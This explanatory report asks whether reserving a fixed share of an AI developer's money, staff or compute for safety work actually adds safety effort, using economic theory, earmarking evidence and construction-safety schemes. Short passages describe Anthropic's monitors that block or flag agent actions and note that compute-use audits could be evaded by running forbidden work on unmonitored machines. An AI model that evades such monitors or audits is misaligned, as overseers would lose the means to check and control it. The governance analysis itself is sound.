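# Fixed budget shares for AI safety and whether they work

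## What it means to fix a share of spending for AI safety

A fixed share for AI safety is a rule that reserves a stated percentage of an AI developer's money, staff or computing power for work on making its systems safer. Researchers have called for such rules, at least one large company has pledged one, and in December 2026 a California senator put one into a bill. Supporters worry that a company under competitive pressure will keep postponing safety work, because it draws on the same resources as making models more capable and serving paying customers.

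A programme manager at a company that trains large AI models could reserve 10 percent of next year's research compute (the computing power used to train and test models) for safety before any team applies for the rest. Alternatively, the manager could reserve nothing and have a committee approve the best requests from all teams. In January, a safety team with reserved compute can plan an experiment for October, knowing that its compute won't be diverted to a product launch in June. The drawback is that in some months the safety team may have nothing very good to run while a strong proposal from another team waits. Having all teams compete avoids that waste and lets the company raise the safety share to 25 percent the month after an alarming test result, but the committee could also approve only 3 percent every month.

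The manager's reserve is an earmark, or ring-fence, which is a rule that sets resources aside for one purpose only. It is also a fixed share, because the manager states it as a percentage. A promise of $50 million would be an earmark but not a fixed share. The total from which a percentage is taken is called the base, and the choice of base can matter as much as the percentage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion for training models. A 10 percent share would have been about $970 million if the base were all expenses, but about $410 million if it were training costs.

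The amount a fixed share provides also rises and falls with the total. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) describes a scenario in which a company's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share gives safety twice as much compute after six months. In a shrinking company, the same rule cuts the safety budget.

A 10 percent share is a floor if the manager means "at least 10 percent" and a ceiling if the manager means "at most". A floor can also act as a ceiling, because a team that already has its guaranteed 10 percent may find it hard to get more. A ceiling can instead apply to capability research, meaning work that makes models more able as opposed to safer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a cap and uses 15 percent of compute as its example. The cap frees compute but does not ensure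 that any of it goes to safety, because the company could sell all of it to customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, includes two floors among its proposals: 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company publishes. These leave at most 5 percent for everything else, which puts a tight ceiling on capability research.

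All of these percentages set inputs, which are what a company spends. Outputs are what the spending produces, such as a working monitor or a test that reliably detects a dangerous skill. Outcomes are changes in accidents or risk. The manager can set the input directly, but the output depends on the people who do the work, and the outcome depends on much that happens outside the safety team.

### Money, staff and compute

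Money is the most flexible resource to reserve because it can pay for salaries, chips or an outside auditor. It is also the slowest to become useful when something other than money is scarce. A share of staff protects people's time and skills. These matter because, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, training bigger models on more computing power will not solve the open problems in safety, which need their own research and engineering. A share of compute protects time on the chips. Larsen and Dean suggest measuring it in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour), with a conversion so that an hour on a newer, faster chip counts for more.

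Compute is often scarce at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Capability research, safety research and customers all use the same chips, and Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Compute is scarce even though labs spend heavily on it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. A safety team with a generous budget can still have to wait for compute if it has no allocation on the cluster.

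Staff and compute are only partly substitutes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. One formula Tadepalli uses makes research progress proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

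If a team keeps its people but loses half its compute, the formula predicts 73 percent of its earlier progress, and the team would need about 76 percent more labour to make up the loss. The formula describes progress in AI software generally, and the exponents for safety research could well differ. Even with different exponents, a rule that reserves headcount but leaves compute open to competition probably protects only one of the two inputs the team needs.

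Some safety work needs little compute. Anthropic put safety research at about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, reports that the company called this share a poor gauge of total effort, because safety research does not usually use computing power on the scale of frontier training. The AI Futures Project adds that compute-heavy safety work needs compute at two different times. Some experiments need it in advance, to do the science, while monitoring needs it for as long as the model is running. The compute needed for monitoring therefore grows with the model's use, regardless of the research budget.

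### The work the share pays for

Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and includes attempts to understand a model's inner workings. Evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems, or whether it is inclined to. Control measures limit the damage if a model pursues the wrong goals anyway. The most familiar is monitoring, in which software or people watch what a model does and step in. Misuse safeguards deal with harmful use by customers, and Larsen and Dean count "safeguard classifiers", programs that check for misuse, as a separate use of compute. Security protects models from theft and tampering.

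Some of these activities, such as monitoring, can be very different from what most people picture as research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that a real-time system had blocked about 0.002 percent of the actions. A second system reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. This is a continuous operation with running costs, more like security work than laboratory research. Whether it belongs in a research share depends on how that share is defined, and Anthropic's 6 percent excludes the compute for its safety classifiers.

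Bengio and colleagues define safety more broadly. Their list includes robustness in unfamiliar situations, methods to reduce bias, and defences against AI-enabled attacks on society. They want at least a third of AI research budgets to go to this whole list and ethical use combined. Their third is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, because the two figures cover different work and are shares of different totals. Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work, since much work makes a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider an exact sorting infeasible.

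### From promise to lower risk

For the manager's 10 percent to make anyone safer, several things have to happen in order. The company promises the share, specifying what it is a percentage of and what period it covers. The resources arrive when the safety team can use them, and the team spends them on safety. This spending adds to what the company would have spent on safety anyway. The extra work then produces something useful, and that reduces risk.

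Each step can lose part of what the step before delivered. Suppose a company promises 10 percent of its research compute to safety but delivers only 8 percent because a training run overran. One percentage point of that goes to experiments that mainly improve the product, which leaves 7 percent. If the company would have put 5 percent into safety without the rule, the rule has added 2 percentage points. Economists call this added amount additionality. If the company had been planning to spend 7 percent anyway, the rule would have added nothing, but the company could still have accurately reported that it spent 7 percent of its research compute on safety.

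The last two steps are harder to put numbers on. A team that suddenly doubles its compute may not have enough good experiments ready, a limit known as absorptive capacity. And useful work lowers risk only if someone acts on it. For example, an evaluation that finds a dangerous skill doesn't lower risk if the company still releases the model on schedule with the safeguards it had already planned.

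Evidence is strongest for the early steps and weakest for the final one, mostly because the early steps leave better records. A promise is a document, and the arrival and use of the promised resources leave traces in a computing cluster's logs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The obvious way to cheat is to run forbidden work on machines that the auditors do not effectively monitor. Companies may agree to some of this checking voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor figures like the company's compute allocation.

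Company records can't show what a company would have spent under a different rule, so measuring additionality requires a comparison with similar companies or with the same company earlier. Assessing usefulness requires expert judgement. Many advocates of a share care most about the risk of losing control of an AI system, which has no accident rate to track because the catastrophe they fear has not happened.

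That final step has only been modelled. In Gan's scenario, shifting compute from customers to safety, with more of it shifted early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. The starting figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an illustration and said it was very uncertain about it. With a starting figure of 25 percent, the same policy cuts the probability to 14 percent. Gan is clear that these results follow from risk judgements built into the scenario and are not estimates of real probabilities. In particular, the model assumes that safety research accumulates knowledge which scales down later danger. The assumption is reasonable, but a sceptic of fixed shares would want to see it demonstrated.

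To deal with part of this uncertainty, the AI Futures Project would start its floor at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. It would raise the floor towards 25 percent only once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress.

### Four kinds of commitment

How firmly a company's promise holds depends on who can act if the company breaks it. The manager's 10 percent, as described so far, is a voluntary internal rule. The manager can start it immediately without anyone's permission, but the manager's superiors can end it just as quickly, perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing. Companies do adopt voluntary rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes voluntary and unilateral steps, including bringing in outside evaluators with access like that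 of employees, which the company hopes "to formalize over time".

When a company announces its rule, it makes a public pledge that employees, journalists and customers can hold it to. OpenAI did this in 2023 when it promised 20 percent of the compute it had then secured. Companies can also make pledges together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The penalty for breaking a pledge is embarrassment, and its severity depends on whether outsiders can detect the breach, which is hard when the pledge has a vague base or no reporting date.

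If a safety share is written into a contract, the other party to the contract can enforce it. A research funder could make a grant conditional on a 10 percent safety share, or a government department could include the share in its terms for buying an AI system, and either could withhold payment or go to court if the term was broken. But enforcement depends on that party, which may care more about prompt delivery than about the safety clause. The term also applies only to work under the contract, so a share agreed for one government project doesn't bind the company in the rest of its research.

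A legal duty binds every company that meets the statute's definition, including those that would never have volunteered. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, would create such a duty. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who endorses the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would set minimum spending on safety and security and proportional limits on the compute used for AI research and development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the compute limits would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous twelve months and had trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Legislators may still change any of these terms or reject the bill.

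Most of the serious federal bills in the United States would use a gate instead of a fixed share. A gate is a safety condition that a company must meet before it trains, uses or releases a model, however much that costs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three such bills as of early December 2026, all of which would set up a regulator to oversee evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. A company might pass a gate after spending 2 percent of its compute on safety, or fail it after spending 30 percent. If the only rule were a fixed share of 30 percent or less, the company that spent 30 percent would have complied and could release its model.

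## Whether a fixed share adds to what is spent

Whether a fixed share increases safety work depends partly on why the company would otherwise spend too little, because reserving resources addresses only some of the causes. It also depends on how easily the company can comply formally without doing more safety work.

### Why safety work loses out

One cause is the way organisations reward people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort between several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a factory worker has to produce output and look after the machine. Output is easier to measure than careful maintenance, and if the employer pays by the unit, the worker produces more and neglects the machine.

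The model gives a formula for how strongly an employer should reward the measured task. Leaving aside the employee's dislike of uncertain pay, the best reward for an extra hour of measured work is

$$\text{reward} = B_1 - s \times B_2$$

Here *B*<sub>1</sub> is the value to the employer of an extra hour of measured work, *B*<sub>2</sub> is the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and *s* is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. Suppose an hour of capability research is worth $100 to a lab, an hour of safety research is worth $160, and each added hour of capability research takes half an hour from safety. The lab should then reward capability research at $20 an hour. If safety research were worth $200 an hour, the best reward would be zero.

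Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove an extreme version, in which a client can check whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. The client does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus, which seems plausible for most researchers.

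A lab can't easily remove its rewards for capability research, since many of them come from customers and investors. But an employer can also protect a neglected task by restricting the tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives" and that employers use them extensively where performance is hard to assess. A fixed share is a constraint of this kind. Their results on job design also suggest that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. For a lab, that favours a separate safety team with its own resources over asking every engineer to spend a tenth of the week on safety.

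The same reasoning also counts against fixed shares. The percentage spent on safety is easier to measure than the quality of the research, so a manager whose bonus depends on reaching 10 percent has a reason to fill the quota with any work that uses up compute. A lab that adopts a fixed share would probably do better to treat it as a limit on what other teams can take, and not tie bonuses to reaching it.

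A chief executive may sincerely promise the safety team in January that it will get 10 percent of compute in October. If a rival releases a better model by then, the executive will have a strong reason to move the compute elsewhere. Safety researchers who expect this will avoid projects that take a year, so the promise can lose much of its value even if the executive keeps it. Governments have the same problem. A World Bank paper describes the purpose of earmarking as protecting a type of spending from "the vagaries of the political process", so that the money flows more or less automatically. Such a rule works only if breaking it would harm the executive more than breaking a promise would.

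The company also doesn't bear the full cost of an accident. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $2 billion, and a $50 million safety project would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The project would reduce expected damage by $100 million but save the company only $20 million of that, so the company will turn it down.

A company may invest too little in safety even when accidents are small and harm its own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The supplier invests in safety before negotiating its fees, so its customers keep part of the benefit and the supplier may invest too little. The travel agencies, by contrast, generally invest more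 than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. In this model, an enforced minimum level of safety raises investment, although a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, where the harm to the public probably exceeds the company's own losses by much more. Gan also cites research on why AI developers competing to be first may neglect safety.

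Research results also reach competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, because it has large upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to others. Its preferred remedies are public grants and possibly compulsory insurance, which might lead insurers to pool the research. Neither sets a fixed share for each company.

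These causes call for different kinds of share. A company's leaders can use a voluntary share to counter skewed rewards and broken promises, since in both cases they want more safety work than their own organisation would deliver. A voluntary share does little about harm to outsiders. Leaders who value the project described above at $20 million will use the same reasoning to set their percentage, unless they care about more than the company's interests. Correcting this underspending takes a law, a contract or outside funding.

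### Strategic buckets

Companies that develop ordinary products face a milder version of the problem. Small improvements to an existing product pay off soon and fairly predictably, so they tend to win funding when every project competes for one budget. Some companies therefore divide the budget in advance by type of project, a practice known as strategic buckets. *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio* (Chao and Kavadias, 2008) models how to divide the budget between incremental work, which refines existing products, and radical work, which looks for something quite different.

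In one model, the right division of resources depends on how long the company commits them. Radical work takes time to produce results, so a company that reallocates its budget every quarter will keep putting that work off. A separate budget gives it that time.

Chao and Kavadias describe two features of the environment that shift the balance between radical and incremental work. The first is complexity, the number of unknown connections between the technical and market factors that determine how well a product performs. Complexity favours radical work because, when many factors depend on one another, small adjustments can get stuck at a mediocre design. The second is instability, the probability that the factors behind good performance will change. Instability favours incremental work because a long project may finish after its results have stopped being useful.

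AI safety seems to score high on both. Nobody fully understands how large models work, which is a reason to protect long projects, but labs also replace their models every few months, and a method that works on one may fail on the next. The theoretical model therefore most strongly supports reserving resources for research that should carry over from one generation of AI models to another. It gives less support to a reserve for safeguards on a particular release, since those safeguards have a deadline and a product team that needs them anyway. All of this is based on theory and simulation about profitable products, and capability researchers could claim the same protection for their own long, risky projects.

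Buckets also usefully divide the decision. Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias (2015), in *Strategic Resource Allocation*, start from the fact that senior managers know less about a project than the people running it, and must decide whether to dictate its resources or delegate the choice. With a bucket, a lab's leaders can fix the total for safety and let the safety team choose the experiments, but they still have to set that total with less information than the team has.

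### How a company can comply without doing more

The economist James Buchanan set out the modern theory of earmarking in a 1963 article, *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes*. He considered a voter who pays for two public services, such as police and fire protection. If one general tax pays for both and officials fix the split, the voter can choose only the total. If each service has its own tax, the voter can choose the amount of each. Earmarking can therefore raise or lower spending on a service, depending on whether voters had been getting less or more of it than they wanted.

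Buchanan's argument holds only if the earmarked tax is what pays for the service and somebody chooses the amount for each service separately. An AI company's safety share often meets neither condition. The same executives decide the share and the rest of the budget, and the safety team may also get resources from the general budget. If the safety share grows by $10 million, the executives can cut the team's general allocation by $10 million. Economists use the term fungibility for how easily earmarked money replaces money already going to the same purpose.

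The simplest case is a floor below current spending. *Does Earmarking Matter?*, a study of American state lotteries, sets out the standard reasoning. States generally spend far more on education than the lottery money they earmark for it, so the earmark barely limits how legislators can use their budgets and should not change total education spending. By the same reasoning, a 5 percent floor should have no effect on safety spending at a lab that already spends 6 percent.

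A floor above current spending requires the lab to change something, but it could just change its bookkeeping, for example by counting its product reliability tests as safety research. Or it might expand the work that the rule covers and pay for this by cutting safety work that the rule doesn't cover, such as security.

### What happened to earmarked money elsewhere

Lotteries provide a good test of the standard reasoning, because some states earmark their lottery profits for schools and others put them in the general budget. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, Evans and Zhang (2007) tracked the 38 states that had lotteries, 16 of which earmarked the profits for primary and secondary education. School spending rose by 50 to 70 cents for every earmarked dollar, compared with about 30 cents for every dollar that wasn't earmarked.

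In effect, 30 to 50 cents of each earmarked dollar therefore went to other uses. But an earmarked dollar still seems to have added 20 to 40 cents more to its intended use than a dollar without an earmark, even though the standard reasoning predicts no difference. *Does Earmarking Matter?* reports a similar figure, about 36 cents. It isn't obvious why a rule that hardly constrains anyone should have this effect. Legislators who sold a lottery to the public as money for schools may find it awkward to cut the schools' other funding. If so, a share that a company announces publicly may add more than the same share kept private. Another possible explanation is that states that choose to earmark care more about schools, which this kind of comparison can't completely rule out.

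Money can also shift between related purposes. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* describes a study of lottery money earmarked for higher education in all 50 states from 1990 to 2009. The earmarks were associated with a 5 percent rise in state funding for higher education and a 135 percent rise in grants to students with good academic records, while grants based on financial need fell by about 12 percent. States faced few safeguards, if any, against using lottery money to replace existing funds. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a reserved share that increases spending on alignment research while spending on misuse safeguards falls.

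However, lottery profits are new money from a separate source, while a fixed share divides money the company already has. A Chinese tax scheme is closer to a fixed share for AI safety. From 2008 it offered companies a 15 percent income tax rate instead of the usual 25 percent if they met several conditions, including spending a set share of revenue on research and development. That share was 3 percent for large companies, 4 percent for medium ones and 6 percent for small ones.

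Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax returns to study how companies responded and found that many reported research spending right at the threshold. The scheme raised reported spending in 2011 by 25 percent among large companies, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones. Some of this increase was relabelling. Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, and Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold. Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research spending was relabelled. That is a percentage of all reported research, so relabelling may account for a much larger part of the increase, though real research also rose.

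A 2013 Indian law requires companies above a certain size to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes such as education, or explain why they haven't. Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu (2021), in *Regulation-induced CSR*, found that total spending rose substantially, and that every million rupees spent on education was associated with an average of 49 more pupils enrolled and two more teachers. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies that had spent less than 2 percent before the law spent more afterwards, but large companies that had spent more than 2 percent cut back.

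Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that companies that had spent voluntarily before the law cut their spending. Columbia Business School, describing an earlier stage of this research, puts the fall at 67 percent. The same companies increased their advertising, which suggests that they had been giving to stand out from competitors and could no longer do so once the law required everyone to give. An AI company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals could react the same way to a legal minimum for safety spending. The Indian law still increased total spending, because companies that had spent little added more than the others cut. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so cuts by one large company could cancel the gains from several small ones.

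### A lab that already spends 6 percent

Suppose a lab has a billion chip-hours of research compute a year and uses 60 million, or 6 percent, for safety. The table shows the effects of three rules, assuming the lab would have stayed at 6 percent without them. The "old definition" counts only the kinds of work the lab counted as safety before the rule.

| Rule | Share the lab reports | Share by the old definition | New effort |
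|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent floor | 6 percent | 6 percent | None |
| 10 percent floor, met with new work | 10 percent | 10 percent | 4 points (40 million chip-hours) |
| 10 percent floor, with 3 points relabelled | 10 percent | 7 percent | 1 point (10 million chip-hours) |

The lab already meets the 5 percent floor, so the rule changes nothing at first. If the lab behaved like the large Indian companies, it might let its share fall to 5 percent, and the rule would have reduced safety work by 10 million chip-hours.

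The two versions of the 10 percent floor look identical in the lab's report. In the relabelled version, the lab takes 30 million chip-hours of work that it was already doing for other reasons, perhaps testing whether its products give reliable answers, and relabels them as safety work. It then needs only 10 million more to reach the floor. Some of the relabelled work may make the models safer, but the lab would have done it without the floor.

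Relabelling 3 points out of 10 is somewhat more than Chen and colleagues estimated for China. At their rate, about 2.4 of the 10 points would be relabelled, leaving 1.6 points of new effort. The Chinese companies had to pass a special audit to qualify for the tax cut. A lab that defines safety for itself and checks its own figures could well relabel more.

The calculation also depends on what the lab would have done without the rule, which may differ from what it did last year. If an alarming test result would have led the lab to raise the share to 9 percent anyway, an honestly met 10 percent floor adds only 1 point. If competition would have led it to cut the share to 2 percent, even the 5 percent floor adds 3 points. A floor below current spending can therefore be worth having as insurance against cuts. If such a cut had a one in four chance of happening each year, the 5 percent floor would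 add an average of 0.75 points a year, all of it in years when the safety team would otherwise have lost most of its compute.

### When a share binds

A share binds when it makes a company do more safety work than it otherwise would. With everything measured in points of the same base,

$$\text{new effort} = \text{reported share} - \text{relabelled work} - \text{what the company would have spent anyway} - \text{cuts to other safety work}.$$

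For the relabelled 10 percent floor, this gives 10 − 3 − 6 − 0 = 1 point. If the lab also cut its security work by the equivalent of 1 point, the rule would have added nothing.

To add to spending, the percentage has to be higher than the company would have chosen for itself. One figure for a whole industry is hard to set, because a floor that makes a company spending 2 percent spend more may have no effect on one spending 12 percent. One answer is to combine a common floor with a rule that no company may spend below its own earlier level. This would prevent cuts like those the large Indian companies made, but a company that expected the rule would have a reason to keep its spending low until the rule took effect.

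A company can compare its safety spending with an earlier level only if it measured both using the same definition of safety. A lab that adopts a 10 percent share should first record what it already spends under the new definition. The lab in the example above would have found that it was already spending 9 percent, and its managers could then have chosen between a higher percentage and a narrower definition.

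To prevent cuts to other safety work, the rule has to cover that work too. Title I, a federal programme for American schools with many poor pupils, requires its money to add to state and local funding rather than replace it. A company could similarly require that security and misuse safeguards each keep at least their present resources while the research share grows.

Someone also has to check that spending labelled as safety research really is safety research. Chen and colleagues found that where relabelling is common, a threshold can work better than an ordinary tax credit, because officials can concentrate their audits on the few companies that claim to have reached it. A law limited to the biggest spenders, through something like the compute limits in California's SB 27, would probably leave auditors with few companies to check. But judging whether an experiment counts as safety research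 is much harder than spotting an office expense in a research budget, and auditors would need access to people who understand the work.

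## Accident records where rules set a safety budget

Most people who ask for a protected safety budget want higher spending only as a way to reduce accidents. Construction, mining and road building have used such budgets the longest. South Korea, Hong Kong and China make builders or their clients set money aside for safety, and the United States reserves part of its federal highway money for making roads safer.

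| Scheme | Amount reserved | Base | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, public works | About 0.6 to 1.2 percent (2018 guidance) | Estimated contract sum | The client |
| South Korea, construction | About 1.6 to 3.6 percent | Materials and direct labour | The client |
| China, construction | 1.5 to 3.5 percent | Cost of building and installation work | The client, through the contract price |
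| China, hazardous chemicals | 4.5 percent, falling in steps to 0.2 percent | Previous year's revenue | The company |
| China, mines other than coal | 3 to 15 yuan a tonne | Ore extracted | The company |
| United States, roads | About 6.7 percent | A state's federal highway money, after some deductions | The federal government |

Accidents fell sharply in Hong Kong and China in the years after these rules began. But both governments were making many other safety changes at the time, and hardly anyone has compared similar sites with and without a reserved budget.

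### Hong Kong: safety outside the bidding

Under Hong Kong's Pay for Safety Scheme, the client lists safety items in the tender documents with the prices already filled in, so every bidder includes the same sum for safety and competes on the rest. The Construction Industry Council (2012), a statutory body for Hong Kong's builders and their clients, says one reason for the scheme is that careful builders are otherwise at a disadvantage when they bid. For example, if two bids for a public contract differ only in that one allows HK$2 million for safety and the other HK$500,000, the second is HK$1.5 million lower and wins.

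The government tried the idea on three contracts after a decision in January 1993 and extended it to many more public works contracts from April 1996. The *Pay for Safety Scheme* (2018), a chapter of the Development Bureau's *Construction Site Safety Manual*, applies it to works contracts of HK$20 million or more, with exceptions such as contracts lasting a year or less. The safety items used to come to about 2 percent of the contract sum, but the 2018 revision lowered the guide figure to between 0.6 and 1.2 percent. The manual's index lists another revision of the chapter in December 2024, so a client copying the scheme should take the percentage from that version.

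The percentage is only a guide. Officials are supposed to price each item realistically even if the total exceeds 1.2 percent, which the bureau considers almost inevitable on small contracts. Very large or very simple contracts may need less. In effect, the client prices a list of precautions and then checks the total against a percentage. An AI company that announces 10 percent and then looks for ways to spend it is working in the opposite order.

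The list of payable items is short and concrete. Chan, Chan and Choi (2010), in *An empirical survey of the benefits of implementing Pay for Safety Scheme*, set out the standard ones:

- a safety plan, with regular updates
- a safety officer
- two site safety committees, one linking the builder with subcontractors and workers and the other linking the builder with the client
- a weekly safety walk around the site
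- training for new arrivals, for skilled trades and in short talks on site
- participation in safety campaigns

The client pays for an item only after the builder has done it properly. Site staff check a part-time safety officer's hours in the site diary. Training payments depend on how many workers attend. The client pays for a committee meeting only after the builder has completed the follow-up actions in the minutes.

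The client pays the largest part of the money for the weekly walk, according to the Construction Industry Council. Representatives of the client and the builder inspect the site together, list the defects and agree on dates for fixing them. If the builder misses those dates, the client pays nothing for that week's walk. Some contracts also require an independent safety audit every three months. The builder is paid for the audit only if it scores at least 70 percent for both its management system and its work on site. A score below 60 percent for either leads to an adverse report on the builder's performance.

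The sums are modest. On a HK$200 million contract, 1.2 percent is HK$2.4 million over the whole job, and a builder who skips one weekly inspection loses a small fraction of that. The inspections probably matter at least as much as the payments, because they bring the client onto the site every week with a list of the previous week's defects.

#### What happened to accidents in Hong Kong

Chan and colleagues report that construction accidents in Hong Kong fell by 84.5 percent between 1998 and 2007. Accidents per 1,000 workers fell by 75.6 percent, to 60.6. Deaths fell from 56 to 19, and the death rate fell by 46.6 percent. Companies can leave a minor injury unreported much more easily than a death, so the smaller fall in the death rate may better reflect how much safer the sites became.

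These before-and-after figures cover the whole industry, including private sites that mostly had no such scheme, so the decline can't be credited to the rule. Private developers and builders launched a voluntary version in 2005, but only 54 sites had joined by February 2009.

Public sites had a lower accident rate than the industry as a whole. The yearbook chapter *Land, Public Works and Utilities* gives a rate of 19.1 accidents per 1,000 workers for public works contracts in 2004, while Chan and colleagues give 64.3 for all construction in 2006. But public sites were already much safer when the scheme covered only the three trial contracts. A speaker in a Hong Kong Urban Council debate put the injury rate on government building projects at 69 per 1,000 workers in 1994 and 48 the following year, compared with 236 for the industry.

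Between 1995 and the mid-2000s, the rate for public sites fell from 48 to 19.1, a drop of 60 percent, while the rate for the whole industry fell from 236 to 64.3, a drop of 73 percent. If the scheme had been the main cause of the improvement, public sites should have improved faster than the rest, but they didn't. The comparison is crude because the years don't match exactly, the 1995 figure covers only government building projects, and a rate that is already low may be harder to reduce. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the reserved money explains the lower rate at public sites.

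The government introduced independent safety audits in 1996, alongside the scheme, and planned to suspend builders with poor safety records from bidding for its contracts. The rate of non-fatal accidents had already fallen by 33 percent in 1995 on the contracts for Hong Kong's new airport, which the government left out of the 1996 extension.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a government safety unit's review, cited by Chan and colleagues. It found that contracts under the scheme generally had better safety performance than contracts for similar work outside it. Chan and colleagues give no effect size. Contracts outside the scheme also tend to be smaller or shorter, and their builders may have less experience managing safety.

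For their own study, in 2009, Chan and colleagues asked 145 people with experience of the scheme to rate its benefits. Respondents rated more safety training highest, followed by greater awareness of safety, encouragement to develop a safety management system, and stronger commitment. The answers are good evidence that the scheme changed what builders did, since a client who pays for each worker trained should get more training, but weak evidence about its effect on accidents, because the respondents were clients and contractors using the scheme and had no similar group of sites to compare with.

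There appears to be no credible controlled estimate of the scheme's effect on injuries or deaths. The Construction Industry Council's *Reference Materials* for a newer scheme, the Safety Incentive Payment Scheme, describe the death rate as still relatively high despite the decline in accidents. The newer scheme includes a plan for managing high-risk activities, which seems a sensible change because a general list of meetings and training sessions may be better at preventing common injuries than at preventing the falls and collapses that kill people.

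### South Korea: a percentage for almost every site

South Korea has required a safety budget in construction since February 1988. The client must include it in the price and pay it to the builder, who may spend it only on preventing accidents and protecting workers' health. The requirement covers almost every construction project worth 20 million won or more, including private ones. This is much broader than the Hong Kong scheme, so researchers have very few sites without a required budget to use for comparison.

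The employment ministry sets the percentages by type of work and size of project, and applies them to the cost of materials and direct labour. For large building projects, the rate rose from 1.97 to 2.37 percent in January 2025, so a project with 10 billion won of materials and direct labour must reserve 237 million won. The rate is now 2.60 percent for large civil engineering projects, such as roads, and 3.11 percent for large heavy construction projects, such as dams and tunnels. Smaller projects pay a higher percentage or a percentage plus a fixed sum. Asia Economy's *Expansion of Construction Safety and Health Management Expense Usage* gives the typical cost as 2 to 3 percent of the total construction cost, but the share of the total is lower than the official rate because the total also includes overheads and profit.

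Permitted spending includes safety managers' wages, guard rails and other safety installations, protective equipment, training, safety inspections and health protection. The ministry has changed how it writes this list. *건설업 산업안전보건관리비의 현황 및 문제점 분석* (이, 정 and colleagues, 2010), a Korean conference paper on the scheme's problems, describes the old approach, which named each item that a builder could buy. Builders worried that inspectors would treat anything else as misuse, even if it plainly served safety, so they sent the ministry many questions, which took officials a lot of time to answer.

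In 2012 the ministry reversed its approach. It defined eight categories of spending and listed only what builders could not buy, according to 설비건설's *'건설업 산업안전보건관리비 계상 및 사용기준' 개정·시행* (2012), a notice in a Korean trade journal. In June 2022 the ministry widened the permitted uses again to include smart safety equipment. Useful methods change much faster in AI than in construction, so an AI company whose spending list names particular tests may soon be paying for outdated tests and refusing better ones.

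Enforcement relies partly on the client, who can deduct or reclaim money that the builder hasn't used or has spent on something else. Misuse can also bring an administrative fine of up to 10 million won. Under the 2012 revision, clients and site supervisors reviewing the spending on small and medium projects were to check whether the builder had a contract for technical guidance from accident-prevention specialists. Small builders may not know which precautions their site needs, so money alone might not help them much.

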